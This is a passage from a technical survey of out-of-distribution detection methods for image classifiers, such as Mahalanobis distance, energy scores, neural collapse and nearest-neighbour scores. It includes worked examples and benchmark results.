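| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B-CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
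| ViT-B-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B-miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Within six of the seven networks, detection is better when the deviation is lower, but this relationship does not hold across networks. ConvNeXtV2-B has one of the highest deviations but the lowest FPR95 with plain features, while ViT-B-miil has the second-lowest deviation and the second-highest FPR95. How well the features fit the shared covariance therefore does not by itself determine whether M succeeds.

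Unit length made detection worse for three of the 44 networks. Two were ViT-B-augreg and its larger version, ViT-L-augreg, whose FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. Müller and Hein explain that the feature norms of these networks vary little and don't correlate with M, so there was nothing to correct. They don't know why this training recipe produces such regular features. Detection with M is also sensitive to changes in the final training. ViT-B-augreg2 starts from the same pretrained network as ViT-B-augreg and differs only in the learning rate and augmentations used in its final training. It classifies slightly better, but its FPR95 with plain M is more than twice as high.

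The third exception was a ResNet-50, whose average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its FPR95 improved from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but worsened from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images. A ResNet-101 showed the same split, although its average still improved slightly. For these networks, the feature norm may have contained useful information about images very different from the training data, and dividing by the norm removed it.

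### Neural collapse

All these tests describe networks after training. A separate line of research asks what training does to the clusters. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), by Papyan, Han and Donoho, studied networks that continue to train after they classify every training image correctly. During this phase, the features and the final layer approach a simple geometric arrangement, which the paper calls neural collapse. It has four parts:

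- The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, so the variation within classes becomes negligible.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and equally far apart. The cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
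- The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest by ordinary distance.

Collapse would produce well-separated clusters, but it would not make them Gaussian, because its four properties don't determine the shape of the variation that remains within classes. M measures displacements relative to that variation. If all features, ID and OOD, shrank by a factor of ten, every variance would shrink by a factor of 100 and M would stay the same. Detection improves only if the known classes become tighter relative to their distances from unfamiliar images.

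The features of new ID images may not collapse as those of the training images do. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that they did not for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. If a detector estimates Σ from the training images and the features of new ID images spread more widely than Σ indicates, those images get high scores, and the threshold has to be raised to accept them.

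How far a network has collapsed appears to affect which detectors suit it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured collapse in eight ways on the training features of networks for small images. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the training method. Scores based on class prototypes or decision boundaries performed better as collapse increased. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 used the measurements to choose a shortlist of detectors for ResNet-18 networks. The best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single detector did.

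### Using the distances to all classes

Computing M requires the distance to every class, but M uses only the smallest. Kim and Yoon (2026) observed in *MahaVar* that an ID image is close to one class and roughly equally far from the rest, while an OOD image tends to be rather far from every class, so its distances vary less.

Suppose there are ten classes, and an ID image has a squared distance of 0 to its own class and 100 to each of the other nine. The variance of the ten distances is 900. If an OOD image has a distance of 60 to the nearest class and 100 to the others, the variance is only 144. MahaVar subtracts this variance from M, after scaling the features to unit length:

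s(x) = M(x) − α Var_c[M_c(x)]

The constant α determines how much the variance counts.

In this example the variance adds nothing new, because it depends only on the nearest distance. Neural collapse explains when it could add something. Kim and Yoon assume that the class means have the arrangement described above and that each ID image stays within a limited distance of its own mean. For unit-length features and ordinary distance, with class means of length R centred on zero, the variance of the squared distances is then

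4R²ρ / (K − 1)

where ρ is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. Suppose an ID and an OOD image are equally far from their nearest class mean, but the ID image is displaced towards other known classes and the OOD image in a direction unrelated to any class. The OOD image has a smaller ρ and a lower variance, so the additional term can separate two images that the nearest distance cannot.

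Real ID images don't lie entirely in the space of the class means. Kim and Yoon therefore checked the weaker claim that ρ is higher on average for ID images than for OOD ones. This claim held in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

Detection improved slightly. Averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B with ImageNet as the ID set, the AUROC rose from 0.878 with Mahalanobis++ to 0.886, and the FPR95 fell from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance alone had an AUROC of 0.60, so it works only as a correction to M. The AUROC gain was about 0.012 on the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B but only 0.003 on the ViT-B. This agrees with the theory, because 1,000 equally spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions and the ViT-B has 768 features.

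Kim and Yoon chose α using validation sets that contain OOD images, so the detector has had prior exposure to such images. For the ResNet-50, an α of 0.05 worked best, and raising it to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 0.93 to 0.89. They also tried a version that uses a ratio instead of α, which did about as well on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.882.

Another of their comparisons is more relevant to the Gaussian model. With features scaled to unit length, the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean, which ignores covariance, had an average AUROC of 0.874 on the same three networks. Including the covariance raised the average to 0.878, while M with unscaled features reached 0.80. On these networks, scaling features to unit length therefore improved detection much more than including the covariance did.

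### Which properties predict success

If deviations from a shared covariance don't predict where M works, some other property of the features might. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (ICML 2026), Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz looked for one by comparing many pretrained networks. They used only measurements on ID features and settled on a combination of two measurements.

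One is the local intrinsic dimension m, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data spread around a typical point. In an m-dimensional region, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to r^m, so most of a point's neighbours are nearly as far away as the most distant of them if m is large. The estimate uses the distances r_1 to r_50 from a point to its 50 nearest neighbours:

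m = −1 / (average over j of log(r_j / r_50))

If the average logarithm is −0.1, for example, m is 10. The final value is the average over the dataset.

The other measurement describes how quickly the within-class variances decrease from the widest direction to the narrowest. Janiak and colleagues fitted a straight line to log λ_k plotted against k and measured its steepness |s|. A steepness of 0.01 means that each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before. Networks with a lower product m|s| generally had a lower FPR95, both for M and for its relative version. Neither measurement was sufficient alone. Classification accuracy was also a poor guide, since networks that were more than ten percentage points more accurate often did no better at detection.

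They then tried to use the product to improve detection, by generalising the scaling to unit length:

z_β = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 scales them to unit length. Values in between reduce the differences in norm without removing them, and negative values increase them. The best β between −2 and 2 varied widely with the network and the OOD set. Janiak and colleagues therefore chose β for each network from the curve of m|s| against β, without using OOD images.

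Over 12 transformers and five OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with plain features, 36.0% with features scaled to unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β. These gains are much smaller than the one Müller and Hein reported for their 44 networks, so the benefit of unit length depends heavily on which networks are compared. Choosing β also avoided the occasional harm from unit length. On a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k, unit length raised the FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, but the chosen β kept it at 25.3%.

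Networks with a lower product m|s| tend to be better at detection. Within a single network, however, the curve usually rises to a peak and then falls, and the selection rule picks the β at the peak, where m|s| is highest. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern between networks need not determine the best setting within one. They propose an explanation based on how much the logarithm of M varies among ID images. A formula fitted to m, |s| and the straightness of the variance curve followed this variation as β changed, but the median rank correlation was only 0.54, and the correlation differed greatly between networks. The product may help to choose between networks or settings, but lowering it does not always improve a detector.

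### Activations of language models

A language model has no fixed list of classes as an image classifier does, so detectors for text often fit a single Gaussian instead of one per class. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) does this separately for each layer. It computes the mean and covariance of the activations on a trusted set of texts, then measures how far the activations for a new text are from that mean. One variant measures the distance only along the directions with the largest variance.

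For text, the model also produces a separate vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some detectors average a text's token vectors and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the average. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives an artificial example of how this can fail. If half the tokens of every familiar text have the value +1 and the other half −1, the average is 0. An unfamiliar text whose tokens all have the value 0 has the same average, so no distance computed from the average can tell them apart, even if a Gaussian describes the averages well.

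## The energy score

The energy score uses only the outputs of the network's final layer, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, which ignores that layer and uses the penultimate features. The score combines the K logits into one number, so it needs no class means, covariance matrix or access to the training images. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* as a replacement for the maximum softmax probability in any trained classifier.

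### From logits to one number

The energy of an image x is

E(x) = −T log (exp(f_1/T) + … + exp(f_K/T))

where T is a positive constant called the temperature, usually 1. The name comes from energy-based models, which give every input a number that should be low for inputs like the training data and high for others. Liu and colleagues treat −f_k as the energy of pairing the image with class k, and E combines these K energies in the way physicists calculate a free energy.

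At T = 1, the sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times that term. Taking logarithms gives

max_k f_k ≤ −E(x) ≤ max_k f_k + log K

−E is close to the lower bound when one logit is far above the rest, and it reaches the upper bound when all the logits are equal. The bounds differ by log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. So −E is a smoothed version of the largest logit.

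The temperature T controls the smoothing. As T approaches zero, −E approaches the largest logit. When T is very large, −E is approximately T log K plus the average logit, so the detector ranks images by their average logit. Dividing the logits by a large constant before the softmax had improved ODIN's results, but when Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 for the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the FPR95 went up. They therefore recommend T = 1, so the score has no parameter to tune.

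A still simpler score takes the largest logit and drops the others:

s(x) = −max_k f_k

The maximum-logit score, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the classifier's largest logit. At T = 1, −E exceeds it by exactly −log p_max, where p_max is the largest softmax probability. The two scores therefore differ by only 0.01 for an image that the classifier labels with 99% probability. The gap grows when several classes have similar logits. If one class has a logit of 5 and the rest are far below, −E is about 5, but if two classes tie at 5, −E is 5.69, so the ambiguous image counts as slightly more familiar. Under the maximum softmax probability, the same image counts as less familiar, because the score drops from about 1 to 0.5.

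### What the softmax discards

A classifier with three classes might give one image the logits (10, 0, 0) and another the logits (4, −6, −6), which are the first image's logits with 6 subtracted from each. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so both images get a probability of 0.9999 for the first class. Their energies are about −10 and −4.

The general relation at T = 1 is

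log p_max = max_k f_k + E(x)

Liu and colleagues use the energy score to explain why softmax confidence detects OOD images poorly. The log of softmax confidence is the sum of the largest logit and the energy. ID images tend to have a higher largest logit but a lower energy than OOD images, so adding the two cancels much of the signal.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number from SVHN, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The largest softmax probabilities were 1.00 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the relation above, the largest logits were about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum-logit score would have separated the two images equally well.

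The example is weaker evidence against the softmax than it seems, because the softmax still ranks the two images correctly, at 1.00 and 0.99. A threshold between those values would be useless if many CIFAR-10 photographs had probabilities below 0.99, but we can't tell whether they do from one pair of images.

### The experiments of 2020

Liu and colleagues compared the scores on WideResNets, a type of convolutional network, with six OOD sets: textures, house numbers and four collections of scenes. The table gives averages over the six sets. The last two rows are for networks that had further training with OOD images, described later in this section.

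| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 51% | 0.76 | 80% |
| ODIN | 0.91 | 36% | 0.77 | 75% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.93 | 37% | 0.84 | 54% |
| Energy | 0.92 | 33% | 0.80 | 74% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.98 | 9% | 0.85 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned energy | 0.99 | 3% | 0.88 | 48% |

The score became popular because it cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% on CIFAR-10 without extra computation. AUROC improved by only 0.01, and it got worse on two of the six test sets. On textures, energy did better at the usual threshold, with FPR95 falling from 59% to 53%, but it ranked the images less well overall, with AUROC falling from 0.89 to 0.85.

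The Mahalanobis distance clearly beat the energy score on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, which score did better depended on the test images. The Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 15% of the textures and energy 53%, but on one collection of scenes the distance accepted 69% and energy 40%. The textures, the house numbers and one of the scene collections count as far-OOD in the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and the other three sets also consist of scenes. These averages therefore include no test on new classes that closely resemble the training classes.

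### Is energy a log density?

Liu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to prefer energy. They describe it as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", meaning that images with a higher energy should be rarer under the training distribution. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the argument out in full. With T = 1 it has four steps:

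1. Give each pair of an image x and a class k the energy −f_k(x).
2. Assume that the joint density of images and classes is p(x, k) = exp(f_k(x)) / Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability 1.
3. Add up over the classes to get the density of the image alone, p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.
4. Take logarithms, which gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. For a fixed classifier, Z is the same for every image, so ranking by E is the same as ranking by density.

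The first step is a definition and the last two are algebra, so whether the derivation holds depends on the second. That step implies that the probability of class k given x is the softmax, which training does test, because the cross-entropy loss compares the softmax with the correct labels. It also implies a particular density for x, which the loss does not test.

Suppose we add the same amount c(x) to all K logits of an image, where c can be any function of the image. The softmax probabilities don't change, so neither does the classifier's accuracy or its loss on any image. But the energy changes from E(x) to E(x) − c(x), so a suitable c can produce any ranking of images by energy, including the reverse of the original. Only one of these classifiers (up to a constant) has energies that match the true log density, and the loss doesn't favor it over the others. The maximum-logit score has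 the same problem, since the largest logit also changes by c(x).

The two images with logits (10, 0, 0) and (4, −6, −6) differ by such a shift. The softmax discards the shift, so the loss doesn't determine it. Energy may still recover something useful from it, but that can't be because training made energy a density. The next section derives the exact form of the missing c(x) for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance.

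### What training does to energy

Liu and colleagues also argue, without the assumption about the joint density, that training lowers the energy of ID images. A training step raises the logit of the correct class y in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability p_k. E depends mainly on the largest logit and falls as that logit rises. Since the largest logit usually belongs to the correct class, training lowers E.

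This is true under a condition. If we treat the logits as numbers that a small step can change directly, the change in E is proportional to

(p_1² + … + p_K²) − p_y

If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the first is correct, the sum of the squared probabilities minus the correct class's probability is 0.44 − 0.6 = −0.16, and the energy falls. If it gives the correct class 0.1 and the others 0.8 and 0.1, the difference is 0.66 − 0.1 = 0.56, and the energy rises because the training step mainly lowers the large logit of a wrong class. Training therefore lowers the energy of images that the network already classifies fairly well.

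The argument doesn't cover OOD images. The loss has no term for them, and they pass through the same weights, so a training step that lowers the energy of a dog photograph may lower the energy of a wolf photograph just as much. The argument also doesn't show that energy ranks ID images by density. The push disappears as p_y approaches 1, so once the classifier is certain of both a common kind of dog photograph and a rare one, nothing in the loss makes their energies differ.

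Something does fix the level of the logits in a real network, and the same training step shows what. The K changes add up to zero, because 1 − p_y is the sum of the other probabilities. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the rows of W or the sum of the entries of b. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks both sums towards zero. After long training of this kind, the logits of any image should average close to zero. (Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the update of each weight separately, don't preserve the sums exactly.)

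In such a network the logits (10, 0, 0) and (4, −6, −6) could not both occur, because their averages are 3.3 and −2.7. If the average is exactly zero, rearranging the softmax formula gives

−E(x) = −(log p_1 + … + log p_K) / K

Energy then depends only on the softmax probabilities, but it uses all K of them, while the baseline uses only the largest. An image gets a low energy if its logits are widely spread, so that most classes have tiny probabilities. That may well be a useful sign of a familiar image, but it comes from the starting weights and the weight decay, not from how common the image is.

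### Whether a density would help

Even a correct density might be a poor detector. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that densities from deep generative models, which learn to reproduce their training data, are unreliable for this purpose. Their experiments include JEM, a hybrid that learns to classify images and model their distribution at the same time, so its training ties the energy to the density. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and house numbers as the OOD set, JEM's density had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the same network's softmax and 0.91 for the energy of an ordinary classifier.

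*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) used images and tabular data to test energy-based models fitted to the distribution of the training data. On most datasets, these models did not inherently outperform other density estimators.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation. It proves that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID images from uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely. A classifier can separate images of animals from noise without having learned how animals differ from cars.

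### Energy as a training target

Liu and colleagues also used energy to retrain the network with OOD examples, and this produces a different detector from the post-hoc score. The new loss adds two penalties to the cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (average of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²)

The first penalty applies to ID images whose energy is above m_in, and the second to OOD training images whose energy is below m_out. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were −23 and −5, with λ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues took the OOD examples from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed images that also appear in CIFAR.

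Fine-tuning for ten more passes over the training data cut the average FPR95 from 33% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 48% on CIFAR-100, and classification error hardly changed. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that uses the same images to train the softmax towards equal probabilities on OOD inputs, reached 9% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues ran their fine-tuning once, which took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

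They also tried a simpler penalty that required only a gap between ID and OOD energies. It stabilized the gap but not the energies themselves. This is expected from the shift argument, since adding a constant to every logit changes neither the cross-entropy nor the gap. Using two separate margins fixes the level of the energies.

The optimum of the fine-tuned version has a simple form. Suppose that ID and OOD examples are equally frequent, and that an image like x is ID with probability p. For an energy between the margins, the expected penalty is

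p (E − m_in)² + (1 − p) (m_out − E)²

which is smallest at

E = p m_in + (1 − p) m_out

With the CIFAR-10 margins, an image that is equally likely to be an ID image or an OOD training image gets an energy of −14. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the cross-entropy, so the network can reach this energy without changing its class probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the classification and energy objectives are therefore compatible, and that the resulting detector ranks images exactly as an ideal binary classifier would if it separated ID images from the OOD training images.

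Fine-tuned energy therefore estimates how likely an image is to come from the one collection rather than the other. This estimate depends on the OOD images used in training. The proof applies to the best possible solution, which a real network with limited data may not reach, but experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from the OpenImages collection and compared it with an ordinary classifier that used the maximum softmax probability. The values are FPR95s.

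| OOD set | Ordinary classifier | Fine-tuned energy |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 48% | 10% |
| Faces | 76% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 66% |
| Average of seven sets | 53% | 19% |

Average detection improved greatly, but near-OOD detection got worse. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the FPR95 rose from 81% to 93%. Plain binary classifiers of ID against OOD, which have the same optimum, also did poorly on near-OOD data. One that shared its features with the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 78% of the CIFAR-100 images as ID. Outlier Exposure, whose optimum also depends on the classifier's confidence in the class, accepted 54%. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy more here than in 2020, from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100.

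Wu and colleagues use the density theory to criticize the fine-tuning loss. Z is constant only while the classifier stays the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and their estimate of Z fluctuated strongly during the process, so lowering the energy of an ID image need not raise its density. Their alternative uses the difference in energy between an ID image and an altered training image, such as one they rotated, blurred or cut into rearranged pieces, because Z cancels when one energy is subtracted from the other.

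On a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC over six OOD sets from 0.90 to 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.80 to 0.88 for CIFAR-100. It doesn't require collecting OOD images, but the results still depend on the stand-ins. AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.75 for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, but rose from 0.86 to 0.91 for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100.

### Which logits carry the signal

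Later comparisons have been less favorable to the post-hoc score than those of 2020. On the same ResNet-18 networks, Wu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.900 for energy and 0.898 for the maximum softmax probability with CIFAR-10, and 0.80 and 0.79 with CIFAR-100. Energy had a worse FPR95 on CIFAR-10, 48% compared with 37%. These numbers may not be comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues follow the OpenOOD benchmark. According to *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), OpenOOD's evaluation code treats OOD as the positive class, which changes what FPR95 measures.

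Gursoy and Mansard tested the three logit-based scores on four ImageNet networks. The values are AUROCs, with near-OOD and far-OOD sets given equal weight.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RegNet | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Energy does better than the softmax on the two convolutional networks but worse on the two transformers, by 0.09 on ViT-B/16. To two decimals, the maximum logit alone matches energy on the convolutional networks and beats it on the transformers, so including the other logits didn't improve energy on any of the four networks and made it worse on the transformers.

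*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to the sign each score gives the logits below the top one. A higher second logit makes an image look more familiar under energy and less familiar under the maximum softmax probability, while the maximum-logit score ignores it. Each score had the lowest FPR95 on one of three ImageNet networks: the maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50d (78%, compared with 86% for energy), energy on MobileNetV3 (64%, compared with 75% for the maximum softmax probability), and the maximum logit on a Swin transformer.

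Whether a network is convolutional or a transformer therefore does not reliably predict which score works better. The answer also depends on the measure. Across six networks, the softmax had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit on five, but the maximum logit had a lower FPR95 on five.

Shijo and colleagues then sorted each image's 1,000 logits from largest to smallest and measured how well each rank separated ImageNet photographs from a set of plant and animal photographs. On one transformer, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated the two sets about as well as the largest did, while the second and 350th hardly separated them. On the ResNet-50d, only the second of these ranks separated them poorly. Energy at T = 1 can make little use of low-ranked logits, because a logit 10 below the largest adds only about 1/22,000 as much to the sum.

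Their own detector therefore selects the useful logit ranks for each network and gives each rank a sign. It puts all the logits it uses on the same scale, then adds the signed average of those at the selected ranks to the largest logit. It selects the ranks using artificial OOD examples, some made by blending two training images and others consisting of unlikely feature vectors. The detector's average FPR95 was 6.7 percentage points lower than that of the maximum logit.

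Gursoy and Mansard suspect that class offsets are another source of error. Some classes may get larger logits than others on ID images, regardless of what a particular image shows. Suppose one class has an average logit of 3 over all ID images and another has an average of 0. A logit of 8 is then 5 above normal for the first class and 8 above normal for the second, but it has the same effect on the energy in both cases. These offsets are constants, unlike the shift c(x), which varies from image to image. Gursoy and Mansard estimate them by averaging each class's logits over up to 5,000 ID images, and subtract the averages before computing the energy.

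The correction did not improve detection. Across the four networks, the average AUROC was 0.813 with it and 0.818 without it. The offsets may be too small to matter in these networks, or they may contain information that helps detection. Gursoy and Mansard don't recommend the corrected energy as a replacement for the original, and use it only as one of three parts of a combined detector.

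## What each score sees and misses

Adding the right amount c(x) to all of a classifier's logits would make its energy match the density of its inputs, up to a constant. Training does not determine c(x), but the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance does. The resulting formula shows which images the Mahalanobis and energy scores will disagree about.

### The term that energy leaves out

In the Gaussian model, class c has mean μ_c and covariance Σ and makes up a share β_c of all images. Multiplying out M_c gives the joint log density of features and class:

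log p(z, c) = f_c − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant

where

f_c = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c

These f_c are the logits of the softmax layer that follows from the model. Adding up the densities of all classes and taking the logarithm gives

log p(z) = −E(x) − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant

The missing c(x) is therefore −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z. The final layer is linear, so it couldn't add this quadratic term even if doing so lowered the training loss.

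M does contain this term. If all classes are equally common, we can drop log β_c from the logits, and then

M(x) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2 max_k f_k

So in this model, M is twice the maximum-logit score plus the quadratic term that energy omits.

The quadratic term matters most for long feature vectors. Multiplying z by t multiplies the part of each logit that depends on z by t, but it multiplies the quadratic term by t². Energy therefore keeps falling as long as some class's logit rises in the direction of z, while M eventually rises. A real network's logits may not match the Gaussian model, but they are also linear in z, so its energy can also keep falling as z gets longer.

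### Four points

A small example shows how the scores differ. It has two features and two equally common classes with means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and Σ is the identity matrix. The matching logits are 3z₁ − 4.5 and −3z₁ − 4.5. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, the background has mean (0, 0) and variances 10 and 1. The last row gives each score's threshold for accepting 95% of points drawn from the two classes.

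| Point | M | E | M_rel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a class mean | 0 | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| (9, 0), far out beyond a class | 36 | −22.5 | 27.9 |
| (3, 5), off to the side | 25 | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Threshold | 6.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The energy score flags only the point between the classes, where both logits are low. It rates (9, 0) as much more familiar than the class mean, although (9, 0) is six standard deviations from the nearest class. It gives (3, 5) the same score as the class mean because neither logit depends on z₂.

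The relative distance flags (9, 0) but misses (3, 5). The two classes have the same mean and variance along z₂, so subtracting the background distance cancels the entire displacement of 5.

M flags all three unusual points, but only because there are few features. With a thousand more features unrelated to the classes, random variation would make these points hard to distinguish from ordinary ones by M, as in the simulation by Ren and colleagues. Energy and the relative distance would stay the same, because they don't depend on such features.

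Scaling feature vectors to length one makes M miss (9, 0), which it had correctly detected. Both (9, 0) and (3, 0) become (1, 0), so no score computed from the scaled vectors can tell them apart. The point (3, 5) becomes about (0.51, 0.86), which is 59 degrees from the nearest class mean and still looks unusual. The point (0, 0) has no direction, so it can't be scaled. Scaling helps M on most networks because the lengths of their feature vectors vary in ways that don't fit the Gaussian model, but it also removes any real evidence in the length.

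### Directions that the logits ignore

The blind spot at (3, 5) is much larger in a real network. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, W has 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Its rank is at most 1,000, so there is a subspace of at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions in which every vector v satisfies Wv = 0. This is the null space of W. Adding such a v to an image's features leaves all the logits unchanged:

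W(z + v) + b = Wz + b

The softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy don't depend on the length of v. In the Gaussian model, v changes log p(z) only through the quadratic term. The energy omits that term, which is why it misses v and also why it rewards long vectors.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that exploited this by altering images heavily while keeping the change in their features within the null space of W. The altered images didn't resemble any training image, but the classifier remained highly confident about them. The same work proposed a score based on the angle between the feature vector and the space spanned by the rows of W. *ViM* tested this score on BiT, a ResNet variant, with ImageNet as the ID set and textures as the OOD set. The angle alone had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.81 for energy.

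A network with fewer features than classes may have no null space. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its logits can determine its features. Energy's average AUROC over four OOD sets was 0.95 on this network, compared with 0.78 on BiT. This is only weak support for the argument, because ViT-B/16 was also pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k.

### Distance to the nearest training images

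One way to avoid the Gaussian assumption is to compare an image with individual training images instead of class means. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all feature vectors to length one and measure the ordinary distance from a new image to every training image. After sorting these distances, they use the k-th smallest as the score:

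s(x) = r_k(ẑ), where ẑ = z / ‖z‖

A ball of radius r_k around the image contains k of the N training images. A larger ball means the training data are sparser there. A standard density estimate is (k − 1) / (N × volume of the ball), which falls as r_k rises. The score therefore works for clusters of any shape, as long as there are enough training images nearby to estimate the density.

Sun and colleagues justify the change with a statistical test, which rejected the hypothesis that the features of each class are Gaussian. With many images, such a test can reject the hypothesis even when the departure from it is small, so the result doesn't establish that the departure harms detection. Their comparisons are more informative. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 29% for the nearest-neighbour score and 38% for both M and energy. M accepted 6% of the images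 in one collection of scenes and 84% in another, while the nearest-neighbour score accepted 25% and 48% respectively.

The result on ImageNet is less clear. With a standard ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 55%, compared with 58% for energy. But this advantage came entirely from textures, where the nearest-neighbour score accepted 11% of the images and energy accepted 54%. Energy was better on the other three sets and had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.86 compared with 0.84).

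The score depends heavily on scaling the feature vectors to unit length. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, scaling lowered the average FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to 38%. Without scaling, the detector accepted almost every OOD image. On this network, ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so unscaled ID vectors were far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

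Storing the features of 1.3 million training images takes space, but a small sample is enough. Using 1% of the images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, gave an FPR95 of 54%. The choice of k needs some care, and Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to pick it from ten values between 1 and 5,000.

Nearest neighbours have a different weakness when there are many features. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate it with 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that holds ten of these points on average needs sides of length 0.9958, so the "neighbourhood" of a point is nearly the whole space. They also prove that the estimated difference in density between ID and OOD images can fall short of the true one by an amount that grows in proportion to at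 most

(k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2)

where m is the number of dimensions. With 1.3 million images and k = 1,000, the first term is about 0.24 in five dimensions and 0.997 in 2,048, so adding images hardly reduces it.

This limit is for the worst case. The actual error may be small, because real features are far from evenly spread and their local intrinsic dimension can be much lower than the number of features. In an indirect test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a DenseNet so that each class's logit used only the features that contributed most to it, then applied the nearest-neighbour score. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the average FPR95 from 47% to 31%. The improvement suggests that irrelevant features had been diluting the distances, although retraining also changed the features in other ways.

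### A residual as an extra logit

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the energy score with some of the feature information missing from the logits. It assumes that ID features lie close to a flat subspace of the feature space, and that an image whose features have a large component outside this subspace is probably OOD.

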